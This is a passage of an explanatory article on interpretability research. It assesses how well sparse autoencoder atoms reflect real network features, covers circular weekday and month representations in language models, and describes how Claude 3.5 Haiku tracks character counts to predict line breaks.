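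Descriptions of the atoms also predicted their activations well. One language model wrote a short description of each atom from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the atom. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.90 for fully trained BatchTopK atoms and 0.88 for atoms kept near random directions. Even with a random encoder, about 30 per cent of atoms scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues also replaced the activations of the model under study with the dictionaries' reconstructions. Dictionaries with near-random atoms preserved that model's predictions about as well as fully trained dictionaries of the older ReLU type.

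When a dictionary has tens of thousands of atoms, a researcher will find some that correlate with almost any concept. A clear description of an atom, or a good score for the best of 73,728, is therefore weak evidence that training the dictionary found a feature of the network.

The results are less damaging than the headline comparison suggests. Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained dictionary with whichever control does best on each measure, and no single control matched the dictionary on all of them. The best control for probing with one atom was much worse at causal editing. In tests on two language models, with 30 comparisons for each measure, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing, and 20 for causal editing.

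The controls are also less random than they sound, because part of each one is still trained. An atom that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. If it turns toward a feature at right angles to that starting direction, its cosine with the feature can reach 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An atom can therefore stay "near random" and still learn a good deal about a feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest such cosine to about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell only to 0.68, so if partial alignment explains the result, not much of it is needed.

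In some settings, the editing test can hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. An edit that changed nothing would preserve every other fact and score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the fully trained dictionaries scored 0.53 and most of the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52. None of them edited much there, so we can learn little from their similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the controls alongside any new dictionary and reporting the gap between them on each measure.

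### Different training runs find different atoms

If a dictionary recovers the network's own features, training it again should give the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues fully trained dictionaries with three different random seeds, and all of them explained about 85 per cent of the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the atoms in these dictionaries differed in the way Paulo and Belrose found, variance explained would be no reason to prefer one set over another.

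An atom that appears in only one run may be an artefact of training. It may also be a real feature, if the network has more features than the dictionary has atoms and each run finds a different selection of them. A third possibility is that the network represents some concepts along curves, which atoms can divide up in many equally good ways. A larger dictionary helps to tell the first two explanations apart, because it should have room for the real features that smaller ones missed. In the embedding models that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied, most atoms in a small dictionary reappeared in every larger one, which favours the second explanation for those atoms. The same may not hold for the activations inside language models.

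Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are real either, because every run has the same sparsity penalty and the same bias toward common features. All the runs could give the same wrong answer, such as one atom per corner in the earlier four-corner example.

### Ablation and steering

To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers ablate an atom or *steer* with it (add its direction to the activation) and see how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes inconsistent results from earlier work. Atoms with clear descriptions sometimes had weak or unexpected effects, and steering with the same atom could help on one prompt and push the output the wrong way on another.

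Hoang and colleagues looked for atoms in Gemma 2 2B that support operations on the prompt. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and copy the word that followed it. In another, it had to apply an invented rule such as "Every storpist is a stopin." The researchers selected atoms that were active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and removed them together. They used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. As a control, they removed the same number of other atoms with similar frequency and strength.

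Removing the selected atoms reduced accuracy more than removing control atoms in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type. On a task with invented word labels, removing 9 selected atoms from a TopK dictionary reduced accuracy to 18.4 per cent, while removing 9 control atoms left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The smallest effect was a fall to 95.7 per cent, against 98.3 per cent for the controls. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on these groups of atoms, although it does not show that each atom is necessary.

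The researchers next tested whether removing an atom has the same effect in different contexts. For each atom, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active and ran the model on the reconstructed activation, once with the atom and once without it. Because both runs used the reconstruction, its errors could not be mistaken for an effect of the atom. For each context, they recorded the difference between the runs as a vector of changes in the *logits*, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. They then checked whether the vectors from different contexts pointed the same way.

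Atoms rarely had effects in one consistent direction. Only 3 of 239 atoms selected for operations on the prompt did, counting an atom once for each task that selected it. The researchers also examined atoms selected for changing which country the model places a city in. Among those active in enough contexts, the effects had one direction for 5 of 7,715 atoms in a ReLU dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK dictionary and 6 of 1,750 in a third type. A larger share, between 14 and 36 per cent, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

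An atom can be real without having a consistent effect on the output. For example, an atom that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another. The test also covers the whole vocabulary, so an atom that reliably supports the answer "France" could still fail if removing it also shifted thousands of other logits in ways that depended on the sentence. The selection for the country task included 12,900 atoms, nearly a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, so many of them probably have little to do with countries.

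Researchers therefore cannot work out what an atom does from a description of what activates it. Even the effect of removing it in one context is a poor guide to its effect in another. This matters most for steering, which usually assumes that the same intervention has the same kind of effect in every context.

The result of an ablation test also depends on which atoms are removed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on a type of network that repeatedly updates an internal state. Removing the strongest atoms did no more damage than removing the same number at random, so strength did not indicate which atoms mattered. Both did more damage than removing the directions found by probes, so the dictionary contained something the network used. Hoang and colleagues selected atoms by how regularly they were active during a task, and found groups that clearly mattered.

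When an ablation changes nothing, the same information may have survived elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, notes that it can survive in other atoms, if the dictionary has split the feature over several, or in other tokens, from which the model can recover what the researcher removed. The study used steering in both directions instead. However, steering can put the network into states that no ordinary text would produce. The researcher must also choose how hard to push, and the study's rule, based on the atom's peak strength, was a convention for keeping the output readable.

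### An audit with known features

Bal's artificial network allows a stricter test, because the experimenter knows the true features and can switch them on one at a time. Using a fresh run of the network and its dictionaries, he found the atom whose direction best matched each feature. He then checked whether the atom ever became active when only that feature was present, what happened to the output when he removed the atom, and what happened when he steered with it.

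In the better dictionary, all 22 features had a matching atom with a cosine of at least 0.9. For 2 of the 22, the atom was never active in 500 samples that contained the feature, so removing it changed nothing, even though both cosines were above 0.999. In the worse dictionary, 18 features had a matching atom, and 3 of those atoms were never active. The abstract gives a far higher figure, up to 77 per cent, but it comes from an earlier run and counts all 17 inactive matches among 22 features. Only one of those matches met the 0.9 standard.

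The two failures in the better dictionary occurred because the network had stored pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions, as in the example of two features in one dimension. Features 1 and 8 were one such pair, and a single atom lay along their line. It was active whenever feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was, because strengths cannot be negative. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when comparing atoms with features, so the atom counted as a match for both. Features 0 and 5 shared another atom in the same way.

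Keeping the sign, as Korznikov and colleagues do in their comparison, would remove these false matches, so Bal's result is mainly a warning about one way of scoring. But a researcher who used that atom to monitor feature 8 would never detect the feature. An atom can still be very good for steering a feature that it fails to detect. When Bal gave this atom a negative strength, which the encoder never does, feature 8's output rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

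Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each defined by a few handwritten prompts. He lowered the cosine required for a match to 0.5 because he had to estimate the true directions. Only 7 concepts had a matching atom, and one of those atoms was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. A single atom was the nearest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might respond to a mixture of topics, or the estimated directions might all contain the same irrelevant component, and these explanations can't be distinguished from the cosines alone.

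### Which test supports which claim

Shi and colleagues give their scale of claims six levels. The table sets the tests beside the claims they can support.

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries some information about the feature | A probe that beats a guess made without the activation |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | A probe's accuracy on new data |
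| 3. Identification | The feature directions are correct, apart from their order, sign and scale | Comparison with known directions in artificial data |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activation | Recovered loss |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation, steering and patching |
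| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | Predictions made before new interventions |

Variance explained does not fit naturally on the scale, because it measures neither the directions nor the network's behaviour. A good description of an atom is evidence for the first level, because the atom's strength is computed from the activation. If the description predicts the strength, the activation must carry some information about the property described. Agreement between training runs is indirect evidence for the third level, and indirect evidence is the only kind available when nobody knows the true directions.

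Passing a higher level does not imply passing the ones below it. Dictionaries with near-random atoms do fairly well on recovered loss and causal editing, even though their atoms cannot exactly match arbitrary features. Bal's features 1 and 8 show the opposite case. One atom identifies both features because the third level accepts a direction with the wrong sign, but ablating that atom has no effect on feature 8.

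The sixth level is the hardest to reach with single atoms. It requires predicting, only from what activates an atom, how removing that atom changes the output in a new context, and Hoang and colleagues found that the change usually varies between contexts. The weekday patches in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B came closer, because Engels and colleagues could predict which answer each new position on the circle should produce. But they were testing a shape, and could not have made that prediction from any single atom.

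## How does one get from a list of features to a shape?

A sparse autoencoder returns thousands of separate directions, and its output doesn't show which of them form a circle together. The weekday study by Engels and colleagues is the standard example of recovering a shape from these directions. They grouped the directions of a trained sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of the result.

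### Grouping the atoms

The method depends on how a sparse autoencoder represents a circle. Two atoms at right angles span the circle's plane, but their strengths cannot be negative, so they can reach only a quarter of the plane. The decoder's constant vector can shift the circle into that quarter, but then both atoms are active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If more atoms are available, training can spread them around the circle so that only a few are active for each point.

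Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial points distributed evenly around a circle. The sparsity term of the loss fell from 1.93 with two atoms to about 1.27 with ten, and the ten atoms spread out around the circle. Two training runs placed the ten atoms at different angles, so there was no reason to treat any particular atom as a feature.

Neighbouring atoms on a circle point in similar directions, so cosine similarity should group them. In the simplest version of the method, we link every pair of atoms whose cosine is above a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. Atoms on opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. For example, seven evenly spaced atoms are 51 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.5 links them into a ring. Five evenly spaced atoms are 72 degrees apart, so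 neighbours have a cosine of only 0.31, and the same threshold would put them in five separate clusters even though they all lie in one plane.

An earlier version of the study, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, offered a second way to group atoms, by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of inputs on which both atoms are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. It would group two atoms that are at right angles but always active together, which cosine similarity misses. The final version uses only cosine similarity, although later work found that cosine similarity often groups atoms poorly.

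Engels and colleagues used a published dictionary of about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They divided it into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which splits a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 atoms. These were too large for spectral clustering, so they linked each atom in the layer 8 dictionary to its two nearest neighbours and deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 atoms.

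The threshold mattered more than the number of neighbours. At low thresholds the weekday atoms merged into one giant cluster, and at high thresholds they separated. The weekday cluster was recognisable over a fairly stable range in between, but the researchers could find that range only because they already knew which cluster to look for.

### Rebuilding activations from one cluster

The next step isolates what a cluster contributes. If C is the set of atoms in the cluster, the restricted reconstruction of an activation x is

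x̂_C = the sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢ over the atoms i in C

Setting every atom outside C to zero removes unrelated variation, provided that those atoms account for it. Leaving out inputs on which no atom in C is active selects the relevant inputs without labels, since a weekday cluster, for example, is mostly active on inputs about weekdays.

In GPT-2 small, PCA on these reconstructions showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, it showed circles for the days and months. The first component was usually intensity, so the circles for days and months appeared in the second and third components. The circle for years appeared in the third and fourth.

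In the Mistral circles, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. So the space between two months is not always empty, but "winter" is also a discrete word, and its position does not show that the model represents a continuous calendar.

Unlike a probe, restricted reconstruction found the plane without anyone supplying the order of the days. But it shows a shape in the dictionary's version of the activations, which might differ from the originals. To check this, Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's original activations on weekday problems onto the plane they had found with the dictionary. The days formed a circle there too.

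This use of reconstruction does not measure completeness. A restricted reconstruction leaves out most of the activation by design, so a clear circle may be only a small part of what the model represents about a day.

### One feature or several?

A circle in a plot could still be a reducible feature, so Engels and colleagues needed an exact version of their criterion. They rotate and shift the coordinates of a multidimensional feature f, then split them into two parts, a and b. The feature is *separable* if some choice of rotation, shift and split makes a and b independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a *mixture* if some choice divides the inputs into two groups that don't overlap in the space, with b always zero in one group. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

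Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two indices. The *separability index* is

S(f) = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one part reveals about the other. A low value means that the feature separates easily. The four corners in the earlier example show why the minimum is necessary. With one yes-or-no feature on each axis, either coordinate reveals nothing about the other. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, each coordinate reveals one bit about the other, but the minimum is still zero.

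The *mixture index* is

Mε(f) = the maximum, over all v and c, of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

In two dimensions, this measure is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. The band's width depends on ε, which was 0.1, and on the points' typical distance from the line. A high value means that many of the points could belong to a one-dimensional feature.

In the plane of the second and third components, the weekday cluster in GPT-2 small had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 1.95 bits and 0.29, so the real cluster is some way from the ideal on both measures. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, lists typical scores for GPT-2 clusters as below 0.2 bits for separability and above 0.4 for the mixture index. Those scores are averages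 over several planes, so the comparison is rough, but the weekdays stand out much more on separability than on the mixture index.

The mixture index is also the one relevant to whether the circle is continuous. Under the strict definition, seven exact points are a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains a lower-dimensional part of the distribution. The same is true of seven spokes. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays are seven discrete states, the cluster counts as irreducible only because the indices measure the degree of reducibility and real activations scatter around those states. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

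### Do the models use the circles?

To test whether the model uses the shape, the researchers needed tasks that depend on a day's position in the week or a month's position in the year. They chose the weekday problems already mentioned and month problems such as "Four months from January is". Random guessing among the seven days or twelve months would get about 7 of the 49 weekday problems and 12 of the 144 month problems right.

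| Model | Circles found with a dictionary | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved | Circles patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Days, months, years | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 | None |
| Mistral 7B | Days, months | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 | Days and months from a probe; days from the dictionary |
| Llama 3 8B | No dictionary used | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 | Days and months from a probe |

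GPT-2 does no better than chance on these tasks, so they cannot test its circles. Most of Mistral's mistakes were exactly one step too early (13 of 18 for weekdays and 17 of 19 for months). A slightly inaccurate position on a circle could produce this pattern, but so could counting the starting day or month. In contrast, 18 of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were Tuesday or Thursday.

For most of the patching experiments, Engels and colleagues worked without the dictionary. They reduced the activations at the day or month token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map each starting day to its ideal position on a circle. Such a probe is weak evidence of a circle on its own, because Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a linear probe can usually map seven distinct averages onto a circle in any order, including alphabetical order. Restricting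 the probe to five components makes it harder to fit an arbitrary order.

A test on a day left out of the probe's training is more convincing. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports such a test, with probes trained on six of the seven days. The results support the circular pattern and extend it to other ordered concepts, although six training examples are very few.

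Each patch moved the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. The researchers ran 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model. Since they computed the new position from a formula instead of taking it from another prompt, it could not carry any other information about the new day. The patches worked well in the early layers but stopped working after about layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

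The circular patch usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components with their values from another prompt. That comparison is biased towards the circle, because the circular patch averaged the rest of the activation, while the other method left it unchanged, and traces of the original day may have survived there. The averaging also means the result shows only that position on the circle is enough to steer the answer when the rest of the activation is uninformative. Testing whether the model needs the circle would have required removing it and leaving everything else in place.

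They also repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral using the plane found with the dictionary, though they still needed labels to fit the circle within it. They measured success as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8, the dictionary's plane averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained directly on that layer. When they applied both to layer 6, the plane scored −2.32 and the layer 8 probe scored 0.029. The dictionary's plane therefore worked across nearby layers, although it was slightly less effective than the probe at layer 8.

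This is the only case in the study where the researchers followed a shape from a dictionary to a successful intervention. They did not test the dictionary's plane for the months of the year in the same way, and they never intervened on the circle of years.

### A position on the circle or a calculation around it?

Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to positions that no real day occupies, using a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, and recorded which day the model then gave. The answer depended mostly on the angle. But these prompts force the model to name one of seven days, so its answer must change abruptly from one day to another whether or not the representation is continuous.

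Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the end of these sentences, the seven weekday names had a combined probability of 0.021, compared with 0.739 for the weekday arithmetic prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the day's activation around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps. The model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a small change at any point affected layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity that extended outwards from the centre like spokes. In ordinary web text, activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

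A model could store the starting day on a circle without using the circle to do the addition. At layer 25 of Mistral, the starting day and the number of days to add jointly explain about 82 per cent of the variance at the final token. After Engels and colleagues subtracted this part, the answers formed a clear circle in the remaining variation. They thought the model might be adding angles, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do, but they did not intervene on this second circle.

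*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on weekdays, months and 24-hour time, searching for a subspace whose replacement changes the answer as predicted. After repeating the circle experiment, they concluded that the mechanism at layer 18 does not seem to rely on a separate circle for each task. They argue that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition. This is compatible with the early-layer patches, which show that the model reads the starting day from its position on the circle but do not show how it calculates the answer.

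### How much did the search find?

Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye. Co-author Eric Michaud reported that only the days and the months looked clearly interesting among the 2,000 Mistral clusters. He concluded that interesting geometry did not seem to be everywhere, at least in these models and with this method.

The indices made the search only a little less dependent on the researchers' judgement. When they multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices another way, the days and years moved up slightly but the months fell to 105th, so someone who did not already know about the months could easily have missed them.

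The study does not establish why the yield was so low. Some high-scoring clusters may have a meaning that nobody recognised. Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, and the indices examined only planes. The clustering may have failed to group the right atoms, or there may be few multidimensional features to find.

If multi-dimensional features really are scarce, the room they take up could explain it. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of low-dimensional subspaces that can fit in a space nearly at right angles to one another grows at least exponentially with the dimension of the space. The exponent in this guarantee is divided by the square of the subspaces' dimension, so it is four times smaller for planes than for lines. If the guarantee is close to the true capacity, networks could fit far more features by using as few dimensions as possible for each.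 But the proven upper limit is far higher, so planes may reduce capacity much less than this suggests.

By contrast, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay on why the positions of feature directions matter, suggests that the circles are probably the visible part of much more widespread structure. Their discovery may reflect a streetlight effect, in which people find things only where it is easy to look. A circle is easy to plot because it lies in two dimensions, and researchers were ready to notice circles because they already knew that small networks use them for modular addition.

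The objection does not make the circles themselves doubtful, because expecting a circle may lead a researcher to notice one but does not put the days or months in order. If we ignore rotations and reflections, the seven days of the week can lie around a circle in 360 different orders, and the twelve months in almost 20 million. Only one order in each case matches the calendar.

The objection does weaken any estimate of how common such shapes are, because we cannot know from a search for flat, familiar shapes how many others it missed. This is a reason not to treat the low yield as evidence that most features are one-dimensional, but it also means that the essay's claim of widespread structure needs evidence from other kinds of shape.

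### The arrangement of the whole dictionary

Some of that evidence might come from the dictionary as a whole. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) treated the atoms of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B as a cloud of points and looked for structure in small sets of atoms, in large groups, and in the cloud's overall shape.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one in the "king" and "queen" example. If one direction takes a country to its capital, the difference between "Austria" and "Vienna" should be parallel to the difference between "Switzerland" and "Bern". They computed the differences between pairs of atoms and grouped the similar ones, but found mostly noise.

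To find out why, they examined the model's activations on known word pairs instead of the atoms. Much of the problem was variation unrelated to meaning, such as word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". If length has its own direction, the differences between the activations in each pair point in different directions even when the step from country to capital is identical.

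Li and colleagues removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find the directions that best separate known groups. The parallelograms became much clearer. But this result came from labelled activations, not from the unlabelled search through the dictionary. The method is also designed to make the labelled groups compact, so clear groups are partly guaranteed. A stronger test would use word pairs left out of the fitting.

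At the intermediate scale, they asked whether atoms that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of about 16,000 atoms were active in each block. They then clustered the atoms by how often they were active in the same block, without using their directions. One large group was mostly active on code and mathematics, and another on ordinary English.

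These groups matched clusters based on direction far better than chance. Their agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average the researchers got after shuffling the labels of the direction-based clusters. A classifier also predicted an atom's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions.

Such numbers rule out chance, but with thousands of atoms even a modest relationship can be highly statistically significant. Atoms with similar directions may respond to some of the same activations, which would make them occur together almost by construction. The statistics of the text could also produce the relationship, as they did for the circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' small model. Random directions are not a strict enough control to distinguish these explanations from a division of labour inside the network.

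At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how much the atoms vary along each principal component. The variances fell roughly as a power of the component's rank, most steeply in the middle layers, whereas atoms scattered equally in all directions would have fairly even variances. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, so the hundredth component has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first. At layer 0 the exponent was −0.24, so the hundredth component has about 33 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but they do not explain why the pattern forms.

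Li and colleagues did not intervene on the model to test any of these patterns. The parallelograms would be the easiest to test because they predict a specific change. Adding the difference between "Austria" and "Vienna" to the activation for "Switzerland" should make the model treat it as "Bern". The large groups and the power law do not by themselves predict how any particular output would change.

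## What happened when both orders were tried on one task?

The weekday study does not show whether a dictionary was necessary to find the circle. Engels and colleagues patched Llama 3 8B without one, but they already knew from other models what shape to look for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, predicts where a line of text should end. They began with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They then started again from a dictionary of features and used the features to find a curve.

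### A task that requires counting

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting the next token in such text must sometimes predict a *newline*, the token that ends a line. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add 9 with its space, making 51, so a newline should come first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

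A person can see how much room is left on the line, but the model receives only token numbers, which do not show how many characters each token contains. It also has to infer the line width from the earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned a high probability to newlines in the right places by the third line.

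### The first attempt

Gurnee and colleagues at first left features out, partly to test whether features were useful. They later attributed the poor results to what they had not known.

The researchers did not know what to look for, and some of their early probes targeted a blend of two quantities that the model represents separately. These are the line width and the *character count*, which is the number of characters since the last newline. One possible blend is the share of the line already filled. This share is 80 per cent at both 40 characters out of 50 and 80 out of 100, but there is room for 10 more characters in the first case and 20 in the second.

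They also did not know where to look, because they did not expect the model to represent line width only at the newline tokens. A probe at the words within a line would miss it. They did not know how to look either, and started with linear regression probes, which read a single number along one direction, while the model represents the count on a curve.

Such mistakes are hard to recognise from the results alone. A probe for the wrong quantity and a probe at the wrong token both score badly, and neither score shows what to try next.

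### From a graph to ten features

For the second attempt, the researchers used a *crosscoder* with a dictionary of 10 million atoms to draw an *attribution graph* for the passage about aluminum. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its atoms can span several layers. Each node in an attribution graph is a feature that is active on the prompt, and each edge is an estimate of how strongly one feature excites or inhibits another.

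The graph separated the quantities that the probes had mixed together. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line fed into features for the distance from the limit. These distance features, together with features for the planned word "aluminum", activated features that predict a newline. The graph also showed that information about width came from the previous newline.

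Two position features were active on the word "called", one that responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another that responded to about 45 to 65. Because the features overlapped and were active at different strengths, the researchers suspected that the dictionary had divided a continuous quantity into pieces.

The features were also hard to interpret. Dozens of them seemed to have something to do with newlines or wrapped text, and the researchers could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured their activations on the synthetic text, where a program could label every token with its exact character count. When the activations were averaged at each count, ten features had smooth profiles, each rising and falling over its own range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. The researchers had used the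 dictionary to choose which variable to label, but they still needed the labels to understand its features.

### From ten features to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages traced a twisting curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated curve in the next three.

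This step did not use the dictionary, so they checked whether the ten features described the same curve. They rebuilt each activation from those features alone and averaged the results for each count. The rebuilt curve lay close to the original, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. Ten features are enough for 150 positions because two or three are active at a time, and their mixture gives the points in between. This test is fairly lenient, since averaging removes reconstruction errors that vary from one token to the next.

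The curve explains why their most successful probe was misleading. A linear probe trained after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That score shows that the activations move steadily in some direction as the count rises, but not that they lie along a line, because the probe doesn't measure how they move in other directions. For example, if the counts made one turn around a helix with a radius of 1 and a height of 1, a probe that read only the height would recover the count perfectly, even though height would account for less than 8 per cent of the variance.

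An R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Another set of probes, which classified the count as one of the 150 possible values, also had a typical error of five. Neighbouring counts therefore overlap heavily, unlike the seven weekdays, which Gupta and colleagues found to be separate states.

Gurnee and colleagues give a reason for the bending. If character counts were spaced evenly along a straight ray from zero, the activation for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the activation for one. Transformers handle such differences in length poorly, and their normalisation steps remove much of the difference. A curve can keep the activations at a similar length and still separate them.

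The ripples in the curve come from a shortage of dimensions. Ideally, the representation of each count would be similar to those of its neighbours and at right angles to all the others, but this takes many dimensions. When the researchers projected such an arrangement into five dimensions, it developed ripples, and points some distance apart became similar again. They call this *ringing*. In terms of features, ringing is interference from superposition. A simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where near neighbours attracted each other and all other points repelled, produced the same pattern. A rippled curve is therefore roughly what to expect when any ordered variable has many values and few dimensions, so finding one is little evidence of how the model uses the curve.

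### Turning one curve onto another

To detect that a line is nearly full, the model must compare the count with the width. It does this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at every earlier one, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query.

The attribution graph pointed to one head that activated the features for an approaching line end. The line width, found at the newline, lies on its own curve. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and width and passed the probes' directions through the head's query and key matrices. The head rotated one curve relative to the other, so that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer did not do this.

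A simplified version, with both quantities on a circle at 2 degrees per character, shows why turning works. A count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head turns counts forward by 10 degrees, the two line up and their inner product is as large as possible. The same happens at a count of 95 and a width of 100, so the head responds when five characters remain, whatever the width. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only scale and multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking at the right distance.

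One head of this kind is not enough, because the first one found gave similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. The researchers predicted that other heads supplied the missing information, and they found sets of about three, each with a different offset. Together, the heads spread the possible distances fairly evenly along a curve in two dimensions. This is better evidence for the geometric account than a good fit to known data, because the researchers used the account to predict something they had not yet seen.

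They also traced the curve in the other direction to see how the model builds it. In the first layer, each of several heads writes its output almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five of these heads together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to averages ranked a randomly chosen place for a newline above a randomly chosen place without one 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the model can't always predict the next word.

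### Removing, moving and misleading the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by setting the leading principal components of the count to zero in an early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no comparable effect.

The researchers note that this test would also damage any other features that shared the subspace in superposition. They think this is less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token. The small effect on other tokens supports their view.

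Patching tested the count more precisely. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c the average at some other count c, the patched activation is

a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They applied this to the word "called" in three adjacent early layers and changed the preceding word, "also", to a count six characters lower. Patching only the six-dimensional subspace still changed whether the model predicted a newline. This shows, though only on one prompt, that the subspace carries a usable count. A similar patch to the two dimensions for characters remaining also worked.

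For the last test, the researchers looked at what else the counting heads do in ordinary text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to code. In a diff, "@@" can mark where to start counting the characters of a line. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length. The heads then attended partly to the "@@", which disrupted the newline prediction.

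They compared 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect on the newline's probability, which was 0.79 in the original passage, and newline usually remained the most likely token. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or pieces of code, such as "||" and "}}". Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to change the newline's probability more. This correlation is not conclusive, since a string that looks like code could also disrupt the prediction in other ways.

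The interventions are better evidence that the count exists, where it is located and which heads compute it than that it lies on a curve. Ablation would do similar harm if the count lay on a straight line in the same subspace, and "@@" would disrupt the same heads. The best evidence that the curvature matters is that the heads' query and key matrices turn one curve onto the other, which they could not do if each quantity were represented by a single number.

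### The complexity tax

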